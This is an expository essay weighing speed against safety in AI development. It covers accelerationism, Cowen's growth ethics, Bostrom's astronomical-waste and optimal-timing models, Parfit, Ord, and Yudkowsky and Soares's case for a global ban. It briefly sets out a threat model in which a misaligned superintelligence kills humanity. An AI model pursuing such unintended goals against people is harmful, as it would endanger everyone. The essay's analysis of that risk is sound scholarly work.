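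Bostrom's formula also applies to population growth on Earth. If humanity could flourish at 50 billion people but would otherwise level off at 10 billion, each year of delay in reaching the larger population would mean 40 billion fewer years of life, equivalent to 500 million lives of 80 years each. That is tiny compared with the loss from delay in settling a supercluster, but it assumes only a richer Earth.

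The weakest step in the loop is from abundance to more people. As countries have grown richer, people have generally had fewer children. South Korea, one of the great successes of economic growth, now has a fertility rate below one child per woman. Andreessen is aware that rich countries are shrinking, but he does not explain why more wealth would reverse the trend. It might, if technology made raising children much easier or let people live much longer. Digital minds would avoid the problem altogether, but Andreessen does not appeal to them in the manifesto.

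Its most quoted lines are about medicine. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously trying to slow down AI in science and medicine, and by asking about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen can answer the first question more easily, because the pause requested in the open letter of March 2023 would have covered the most powerful general-purpose systems, including any that help with medical research. The second is harder for him because if delaying a life-saving technology is murder, someone who hastens a technology that kills people must be at least as guilty, so the charge can't settle which policy saves more lives.

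The charge has little to do with the far future. Andreessen says that "we owe the past, and the future", and that the ultimate mission of technology is to advance life on Earth and in the stars. But he never calculates how much the unborn would lose from delay, and he lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign "against technology and against life". He offers little argument for that description. The manifesto ends with a list of people he admires, with Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top.

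### Cowen's case for growth as a duty

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has made the most careful philosophical case that people owe economic growth to future generations. He is not an e/acc author, and his book *Stubborn Attachments*, which he worked on for about twenty years, came out in October 2018, more than three years before the movement began. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online symposium from early 2019, opens with his own summary.

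Cowen starts from an old problem in economics. Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. He looks for cases where the judgement is easy. He thinks nearly everyone would agree that Denmark is a better place to live than Burkina Faso, and that Denmark today is better than Denmark in 1930. When one society is several times richer than another, disputes about who gains and who loses matter much less. He concludes that a policy is good if it produces the sustained economic growth that leads to the much richer society.

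Small differences in growth add up because growth compounds. If one economy grows at a yearly rate *g* and another at a lower rate *h*, the first will be richer after *t* years by a factor of:

((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*))<sup>*t*</sup>

If two countries start with the same average income, and one grows by 1 per cent a year per person and the other by 2 per cent, people in the second will be about seven times as rich as people in the first after 200 years. Average income will have grown 7.3-fold in the first country and 52.5-fold in the second. According to Cowen, if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were.

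The example can mislead when applied to a delay, because a delay isn't the same as a lower growth rate. If an economy that grows at 2 per cent loses one year of growth, then carries on as before, people at any later date are only about 2 per cent poorer than they would have been. They end up seven times poorer only if the slower growth lasts two centuries. Delaying AI would cost more than 2 per cent a year if AI itself raises the growth rate. If it raised growth from 2 to 10 per cent, each year of delay would leave later people about 7 per cent poorer, and a twenty-year delay would leave them with less than a quarter of the income they could have had. These gaps would last only while growth continued.

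### Why Cowen refuses to discount well-being

Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, argues that benefits don't count for less merely because they come later. If they did, none of this would matter much. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, one death 200 years from now is as bad as 131 deaths 300 years from now, and hardly anyone believes that. Cowen and Parfit had earlier asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert.

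Economists have good reasons to discount money. A dollar today can earn interest, so it is worth more than a dollar next year. But happiness can't be invested to produce more happiness later. People may also be impatient for their own pleasures, but Cowen points out that this doesn't apply to people who don't exist yet, because they aren't waiting.

For readers who want some discount rate but aren't sure which, Cowen borrows a calculation from the judge Richard Posner. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1 per cent and less than one cent at 5 per cent. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is about 19 cents, equivalent to a rate of 1.7 per cent instead of the 3 per cent one might expect. The further ahead one looks, the more the lower rate dominates the average. This helps Cowen, who thinks mostly in centuries, more than it helps anyone who relies on Bostrom's numbers,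 which even a 1 per cent rate would drastically shrink.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Cowen in a blog post also called *Stubborn Attachments*. He argued that most people act as if they care little about the distant future, and that they can hold such preferences without contradicting themselves. He is right that logic alone can't make anyone care. But people also neglect distant strangers who are alive now, and few would take that as proof that those strangers matter less.

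Another objection is that people in the future will be rich anyway. In the Cato Unbound symposium, Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth, asked why he should support policies that make his already wealthier grandchildren wealthier still. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the faster growth in the 200-year example is worth about as much as the whole rise from today's income to 7.3 times that. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, another common assumption, the faster growth is worth only about a seventh as much as that rise.

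Cowen partly concedes the point. He says that someone who cares only about happiness has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level. He thinks the case is much stronger for people who, like him, also value creativity, tolerance and discovery. His argument is therefore mostly about how well future people will live, whereas Bostrom counts how many there will be. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked Cowen to guess how many people are still to come. Cowen suggested an average of 10 billion people for some centuries, but not for 50,000 years.

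Cowen still needs an impersonal standard, because any large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they conceive, and so within a few generations it produces different people. If the world chooses slow growth, its poorer future inhabitants can't complain that faster growth would have made them richer, because under faster growth they would never have been born. Cowen accepts this. He tells Wiblin that the richer future is better because it contains more good overall, and admits that there is "something a little oddly collectivist" about saying so.

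### Rights and stability

Cowen limits the duty to grow in two ways. First, he holds that people have absolute rights, so some acts are wrong even if they would speed up growth. He says little about what those rights are, and his main example of a violation is the torture and killing of innocent babies. Second, growth must be sustainable. He counts leisure and the environment as part of wealth, and he wants governments to protect the environment because civilization can't last without it.

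These limits make Cowen's practical advice much tamer than an accelerationist might hope. He recommends good institutions, hard work, saving and investment. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, observed in the symposium that he starts from the radical premise that everyone who will ever live counts equally but ends up recommending roughly the world we already have. Cowen protested that he also wants to spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, which neither major American party supports. But Callard has a point that matters for e/acc too, because a person can give the far future full weight without concluding that everything should go as fast as possible.

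Wiblin also argued that people already have a strong financial incentive to make the economy grow, so someone who wants to help the future might do more good elsewhere. Andreessen's manifesto contains a possible answer. It cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. If the other 98 per cent goes to everyone else, the market rewards innovation too little, and there may be good reason to encourage it. This argument is stronger for a neglected vaccine than for AI in 2026, when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build it as fast as they can.

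### How often accelerationists argue this way

This argument is uncommon in e/acc's own writing, and brief where it appears. The founding text by Jezos and bayeslord gives no estimate of the number of future people, and the four early goals that Fridman read out include no claim about what is lost through delay. Verdon came closest when he appealed to the people a larger civilization could support, but he did so in passing and gave no figures.

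The founders don't measure value by adding up lives, so they have less reason to use Bostrom's numbers. An accelerationist who did use them would also have to address the conclusion Bostrom drew from them. The strongest version of the argument has to combine Bostrom's estimate of what is at stake, Cowen's reasons for not discounting it, and Andreessen's confidence that AI is the way to achieve it, and none of the three has defended the whole argument.

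### Whether the gains last, and what speed risks

The combined argument works only if faster growth has lasting effects. Cowen told Wiblin that it generally does, because most new ideas don't disappear and later people build on them. He mentioned research suggesting that how well a region was doing in the year 500 helps predict how well it is doing today. But modern growth is only about two and a half centuries old, which is too short a record to show whether a gain made now will still matter in a thousand years.

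In Cato Unbound, Cowen says the weakest point of his book is his fear that progress may tend to reverse itself, so that each improvement is temporary. He thinks his argument survives because, even if the chance of such a reversal were 37 per cent, the 63 per cent chance of progress would dominate an expected-value calculation. That is fair so long as growth does no harm in the bad case. If growth helped to cause the collapse, the calculation could count against growth.

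So the argument also depends on speed adding little risk. Cowen thinks growth and stability usually go together, because poor countries are easier to conquer and rich ones can afford to watch for asteroids. Eli Dourado, another contributor to the symposium, asked how much growth people should give up for greater safety. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, Cowen (2019) answered that better institutions improve both, but wrote that his book offers no solution for cases where the two conflict.

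Cowen said he would refuse to bet the whole of civilization at double or nothing with a 51 per cent chance of winning, because he puts special weight on extinction. The bet would raise civilization's expected value by 2 per cent, but refusing it looks wise if the offer is repeated. Ten such bets in a row would raise the expected value by 22 per cent, but the chance that anything was left would be about one in 800.

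Cowen also limits how far ahead his argument applies. In a seminar summarised in Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, he accepted that existential risk far outweighs growth over extremely long periods, and said that his approach suits more modest ones. In his reply to Dourado, he wrote that his arguments apply best "within current economic growth trajectories". If superintelligence did what accelerationists hope, it would take the economy well outside those trajectories.

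## The existential-risk argument for safety over speed

Bostrom estimates how many possible lives are lost with each second that humanity delays settling space. If humanity never settled space, it would lose all the lives that settlement would have made possible, so he concludes that anyone moved by his estimate should care far more about safety than about speed.

### A delay compared with extinction

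The usable future has an end, because stars burn out. Suppose that it lasts *T* years, that each year of it is worth the same amount *v*, and that humanity reaches it *d* years late. The delay loses *d*/*T* of the total value, whereas extinction loses all of it. If *p* is the chance of extinction, then:

expected value = (1 − *p*) × *v* × (*T* − *d*)

Waiting *d* years to lower the risk by Δ*p* is worthwhile as long as:

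*d*/*T* < Δ*p* / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

When the initial risk is low, the right-hand side is close to Δ*p*, so one percentage point of safety is worth about 1 per cent of the future.

Bostrom reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years". He does not write out the formula or choose a value for *T*, but a future of one billion years gives about 10 million, and a longer one gives more. A higher starting risk also raises the figure. If the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, lowering it to 49 is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years, because the delay shortens a future that had only an even chance of happening.

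| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Longest delay worth accepting, if the future lasts a billion years and the risk is low |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 100 million years |
| 1 percentage point | 10 million years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 year |

The last row also shows how much extra risk an accelerationist can justify. Reaching the future a year sooner adds about a billionth to its value, so it justifies raising the chance of losing that future by at most about one in a billion, roughly the chance of getting thirty heads in a row when tossing a coin. It is hard to see how anyone could show that developing superintelligence a year sooner would add so little risk.

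The number of future people does not affect this result. By Bostrom's cautious estimate, a year of delay loses 10<sup>21</sup> lives, and extinction would lose 10<sup>30</sup> over a billion years. If every star could support a thousand times as many people, both losses would be a thousand times as large, and their ratio would stay the same.

The case for safety over speed depends partly on how long the future lasts. If speeding up progress by a year adds one percentage point of existential risk, the gain matches the expected loss only when the future lasts about a century. Discounting future benefits can have the same effect as a short future. At 1 per cent a year, a steady stream of benefits that lasts forever is worth a hundred times its yearly value, so a year's delay loses about 1 per cent of the total. A permanent yearly risk of extinction also shortens the future we can expect, and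 the philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on this.

Some accelerationists say that each year of delay loses us one galaxy, since the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of our reach. AI safety researchers reply that extinction could lose us all of them. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that events on Earth can affect at most a few billion galaxies. A year of delay would therefore lose less than a billionth of the total, which is about the same as Bostrom's answer.

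Bostrom slightly overstates his conclusion. He writes that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settling space, this outweighs their effect on the date. By the formula, a one-in-a-trillion change in probability would not outweigh a one-year change in the date, but any change in probability large enough for people to notice would. Bostrom tells utilitarians to simplify their aim to minimising existential risk. LessWrong's entry on *Astronomical waste* calls this rule "maxipok", for maximising the probability of an OK outcome.

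An accelerationist can accept all of this and still want to go faster. The formula gives the value of reducing risk, but it doesn't show that waiting would reduce it. If slow progress leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer, the same arithmetic could favour speed.

Bostrom's argument also counts heavily against a permanent halt to AI, because permanently losing humanity's potential would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. If humanity needed AI to reach most of its potential, a pause with a 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent would do more harm than good, even if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Anyone who uses the argument to support a pause therefore needs a credible way to end the pause.

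### Parfit's three outcomes

Bostrom's comparison depends on the judgement that extinction is far worse than even a huge disaster that leaves survivors. The classic defence of this judgement is Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If we count only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" because survivors of the first could continue civilization, and most of the history it could have on Earth is still ahead. If that whole history were a day, less than a second would have passed so far.

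Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, and a study described by the British Psychological Society found that they do. Researchers put versions of his comparison to 1,251 members of the British public. In the basic version, the smaller catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people instead of 99, which should have made Parfit's answer more attractive because the step to extinction now involved a fifth of the population. Even so, fewer than a quarter thought that step was the greater difference. More people agreed with Parfit in versions that drew attention to the long-term future or described it as very good. Many people may therefore reject his answer because they are thinking about the deaths and not about the centuries afterwards, though the survey can't show which way of thinking is right.

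Parfit thought two very different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people could have had. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be a disaster because the greatest achievements probably lie ahead. Parfit himself had the highest hopes for non-religious moral philosophy, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

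The second group matters for the dispute with e/acc. Jezos and bayeslord don't measure value by adding up lives, but Bostrom's comparison still applies to them. Whether the goal is knowledge, great art or the total energy a civilization captures, a year's delay would lose a small part of it, while the end of civilization would lose all that was still to come. The founders could avoid this comparison only by arguing that machines would carry civilization on after human extinction.

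### Ord's case

Ord, who studied under Parfit, bases the case for safety on more than the number of future lives. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), he defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", meaning the loss of the best futures that humanity could realistically bring about. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilization or an inescapable dystopia.

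Ord uses this definition to answer the objection to longtermism that people in the future will be richer and more capable than we are, so we can leave them to solve their own problems. He replies that they couldn't undo an existential catastrophe, and that only we can prevent one in our time.

Ord argues that humanity itself has made our time unusually dangerous. Humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards. If those hazards had carried even a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving so long would have been about one in 500 million. He concludes that the natural risk is probably below one in 1,000 per century. The asteroid threat Verdon raises is therefore a fairly weak reason to hurry, since reaching safety a year sooner would avoid a natural extinction risk of at most about one in 100,000.

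During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Ord writes, American ships were trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface when its captain ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, but the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Ord guesses that humanity would have survived the war that might have followed, but he thinks the incident shows how far our power has outgrown our wisdom. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble and risks the rest of his life for the sake of the next few hours.

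In Ord's view, a person doesn't need to care mainly about the distant future to want to prevent such a catastrophe. He offers five reasons:

- **The present.** Almost any realistic catastrophe would be terrible for the people alive at the time.
- **The future.** It would destroy everything that humanity could have become. This is the reason that moves Ord most.
- **The past.** Earlier generations built up the knowledge and wealth that we live on. We can't repay them, but we can pass on what they gave us.
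- **Civilizational virtue.** A species that gambles with its whole future is reckless and impatient, much as a person who did so would be.
- **Cosmic significance.** This may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life.

These reasons make the case for safety much harder to reject, because a person can dismiss several of them and still have grounds for caution. But they are less useful for deciding how cautious to be. A duty to our ancestors might be a reason not to squander what they left us, but it doesn't settle whether to delay a useful technology for ten years to avoid a 0.1 per cent risk. Bostrom's arithmetic gives an exact answer, but only for people who accept his assumptions about the future.

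In 2020, Ord also argued for putting safety first without asking for slower progress. He thought a united humanity could develop its power more carefully, but he expected that in the world as it is, if one country held back, others would run ahead and create similar risk. He also thought that if the few people who cared about the long term campaigned against technology, they would waste their energy and alienate others. He wanted them to work on better institutions and wiser collective decisions instead. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Precipice*, his strategy is to bring existential risk under control first and then begin a "Long Reflection", in which humanity works out what kind of future would be best.

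### The case for a global ban

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much more drastic conclusion, that governments should ban the development of superintelligence everywhere. *Book Review*, a LessWrong review of their book, explains that the book's title means everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and under conditions like today's. The reviewer agrees but would add "probably" to this claim.

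Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.
2. A superintelligence with other goals would probably use the Earth's resources in ways that killed us.
3. People would have no second chance to correct the mistake.
4. It makes no difference who builds it, so a ban has to cover every country.

The argument depends mostly on its first two steps. Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the questions underlying this pessimism about AI remain unsettled. Yudkowsky was already expressing such pessimism on April Fool's Day in 2022, when he announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" because, he said, humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI. Kraus suggests that the announcement was only ostensibly a joke.

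None of the four steps mentions the far future. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the fate of the wider universe doesn't seem important to their core argument. They point out that most people simply don't want a machine to kill them, their families or their friends. Yudkowsky and Soares do care what happens to distant galaxies, and they fear that a superintelligence would harvest the stars' energy with no conscious being left to enjoy any of it. But they see no conflict between this concern and the safety of people alive today, because backing off from superintelligence would serve both.

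Yudkowsky and Soares oppose building superintelligence now, but they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls that he spent several years as an accelerationist before he realised that alignment would take separate work. He and Soares call "now or never" a false choice because people could take the time to do the job properly, and they suggest that eighty years might well be enough. By Bostrom's method, a delay of eighty years would lose less than a ten-millionth of the value of a billion-year future.

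In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments could agree to wait, because a leader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to race towards it. They compare this with nuclear weapons, which even North Korea has not used against its enemies. They want real monitoring and accept that the countries in a treaty might have to use military force against a country that refused to stop. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. They have also published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, though they describe it as an illustration and say they are not policymakers.

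Enforcement is probably the most dangerous part of this plan. An attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that Parfit described. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, or even a war, to save humanity. That is reasonable if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but becomes much harder to defend as the risk falls.

Yudkowsky and Soares can argue for safety without appealing to the far future only because they think the danger is so great, and they come close to conceding this themselves. If AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, they say, some country might be reckless enough to try it. They believe the real odds are far worse. But many people who worry about AI put the risk nearer to 5 per cent than to certainty, and for them the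 far future may matter a great deal. A ruler who thinks only about power and personal survival might take the gamble, but by Bostrom's arithmetic, removing a 5 per cent risk would be worth a delay of more than 50 million years.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of a vast benefit outweigh any ordinary good. Maximizing expected value easily leads to fanaticism. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10<sup>30</sup> lives, and that a donor can pay either for vaccines that will certainly save a million children or for a conference that has one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of preventing extinction. The conference has an expected value of 10 billion lives, so the theory implies that the donor should let the children die, which most people find absurd.

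Insiders raised the objection too. Yudkowsky discussed a version of it in 2007 under the name "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he had always found the argument from a tiny chance and 10<sup>30</sup> people "a bit like a trick". He compared it to a proof that zero equals one, where you can't find the faulty step but still don't believe the conclusion. He added that people in the humanities are alarmed that anyone would make moral decisions this way.

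Defenders of the existential-risk view usually reply that the risk from AI is not tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are warning about something they expect to happen if development continues on its present course, not a "fringe risk". The reply also holds at much lower odds. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to an expected 410 million deaths, not counting future people. Nobody would call a person fanatical for refusing to board an aeroplane that had a 5 per cent chance of crashing.

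But even if the risk is large, one person may not be able to reduce it much. A researcher who spends a career on AI safety might lower the chance of extinction by only one in a billion. In expectation, that would save about eight of the people now alive, which makes the career worthwhile but hardly more important than every other. To claim that it is, the researcher has to go back to counting the 10<sup>30</sup> future people and multiplying their number by a tiny probability. The reply that the risk is large therefore works better for governments, which might change the odds by whole percentage points, than for individual donors and researchers.

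The fanaticism objection weakens the case for safety over speed less than the case for safety over everything else. Vaccines for a million children look trivial next to 10<sup>30</sup> lives, but the estimated loss from delay depends on the same enormous population. An accelerationist who dismisses Bostrom's numbers as fanatical can't then use them to show that half a minute of delay is a catastrophe.

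The objection is most persuasive in the lower rows of the table, where Bostrom's method recommends waiting a thousand years to remove a one-in-a-million risk. That risk amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. If the technology could cure common diseases, waiting even one year might well cause more deaths than that. Only the enormous number of future people could justify the delay, and it seems reasonable not to let their number decide the question when the risk is so small. People who hold a sensible version of the existential-risk view would probably stop worrying about AI well before the risk fell to one in a billion.

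### Whether it has to be good to create happy people

Bostrom's argument depends on the impersonal standard, under which it is a loss if happy people never exist. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, considers a happy third child she could have had but didn't. Most people would say that Roberts did nothing wrong and that nobody is worse off. But if it is no loss when one happy person never exists, it is hard to see how it is an immense loss when 10<sup>30</sup> happy people never exist.

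One response is that creating a happy life is good, even though nobody has a duty to have children. The couple's own wishes and the burdens of parenthood can explain why they are free not to. This response is consistent, but if more happy lives always make the world better, then a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than 10 billion people who are all flourishing. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid it and still explain our obligations to future generations, but he admitted at the end of his book that he hadn't found one.

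Another response is to find a different explanation of why extinction would be bad. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* lists several that philosophers have offered. Some hold that we have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. A person can want to protect an ancient forest without believing that we should plant as many forests as possible. Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do now would lose its point if nobody came after us. For example, a scientist who learned that humanity would die out in fifty years might see little reason to start looking for a cure that would take sixty years to find.

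These explanations fit the case for safety at least as well as Bostrom's does. Conserving humanity is a strong reason to avoid extinction, but no reason to object if space settlement starts a century late. Someone who reasons this way would reject the claim that delay loses an astronomical amount of value. They would also have to give up Bostrom's figure of 10 million years, since it depends on how much value each future year would contain, and weigh the risk of extinction against what faster progress could do for people who already exist.

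## The argument for speed from people now alive

Someone who counts only people now alive has to weigh those gains and dangers directly, and Bostrom (2026) works out how in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, he asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people matter. His answer is often "soon", even when the risk is high. The working paper began to circulate in February, when Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Cowen co-writes, featured it in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

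Bostrom argues that doing nothing isn't safe, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play walks away unharmed. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will certainly die without an operation that could itself be fatal.

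### Forty years against fourteen hundred

Bostrom's first model allows only two choices: launching superintelligence immediately or never. If it is never launched, he estimates that the average person will live 40 more years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If it is launched, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07 per cent a year in rich countries. If that rate never rose with age, people would live for about another 1/0.0007 years on average, which he rounds to 1,400.

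Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if:

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general version uses death rates. At a constant yearly death rate *m*, a person can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the rate without superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life in each case. Never launching is worth *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, and launching now is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. So launching is better if:

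*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> *m*<sub>0</sub>)

If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

### When waiting makes AI safer

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's second model the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub>, and research removes a fixed fraction *g* of whatever risk remains each year, so after *t* years it is *p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If the launch comes at that point, the average person can expect to live this many more years:

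*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*<sub>1</sub>

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting loses the people who die in the meantime, but makes success more likely for everyone else. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to:

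*p*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, *p*\* is about 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent falls to that level in eight months.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
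| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31, but this is an error, since the paper's own formula gives 31. Waits are longest when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but not negligibly. They are shorter if research is fast, because the work is soon done, or if it achieves almost nothing, because waiting then gains little. Uncomfortably, when research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the model favours launching at any risk below 69 per cent.

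Many of these waits are too short because Bostrom simplifies the death rate. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he has people die at a constant 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the population, because most people aren't old yet. The difference matters a great deal in deciding whether to wait another year. If the risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting one year makes everyone two percentage points safer, while fewer than one person in a hundred dies. With the real death rate, the best wait in that case is roughly ten years instead of eight months. The 97 per cent limit in the first model doesn't change, because it depends only on how long people live on average.

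### Discounting, better lives and extra centuries

Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about more distant years, life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer, and people may value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. The table shows how these change the best wait when research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

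| Model | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% yearly discount | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours caution here because most of the benefit lies in distant centuries, while the danger is immediate. The table shows only a small change, but the change is large where research is slow. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice moves from launching now to waiting 29 years. Discounting also greatly lowers the highest risk worth taking when the choice is between launching now and never launching. At 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and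 1,400 are worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

The prospect of a better life after launch strengthens the case for speed, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, a person with the same discount rate and the same 10 per cent progress should still wait while the risk was above about a third. Launching too early could forfeit that life altogether, and above that level of risk another year of research would raise the person's chance of reaching it by more than the wait would lower it.

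For the last row, Bostrom draws on studies of how people value extra years of life. He points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying on the spot. But the curve he uses isn't very cautious, since someone whose preferences followed it would accept almost a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in exchange for a 60 per cent chance of doubling the value of their remaining years. The risk at launch therefore stays high, at about 21 per cent whether it started at 50 or 80 per cent.

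### Who gains from hurrying

The young and the old have conflicting interests that are lost in an average. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide. If only length of life counts, she gains nothing from a launch this year instead of next, and would do better to wait if another year makes the launch even slightly safer. About one in twenty 80-year-olds dies each year. If the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, an 80-year-old would do best to accept a risk of roughly 30 per cent.

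Bostrom argues that this conflict strengthens the case for speed if benefits to worse-off people deserve extra weight, a view called prioritarianism. The old and the sick can't wait for better odds, and the poor and the miserable have less to lose. He offers no figures for the effect. The young have had less life so far, but he doesn't think that is the right way to compare who is worse off. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a drug, and there is only one dose, he doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

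Bostrom gives more attention to the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70 years. If dying before 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little, the best launch date is much later, because the young could lose their full share of life and the old have little left to gain. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth less in old age mainly because old people are so often ill and lonely. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that a person's eleventh century would be worth as much as their first.

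### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a fuller model, Bostrom divides the work into two stages. Before researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, they can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He assumes this produces a "safety windfall". In one version, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for three or four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, at 5 per cent for the next five years and at 2 per cent after that.

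If such a system existed today and the risk was 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause would be 1.3 years, as long as the rapid progress lasts. The pause would cut the risk roughly in half, so a 50 per cent risk would still be about 26 per cent at launch. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best pause would be just over six years.

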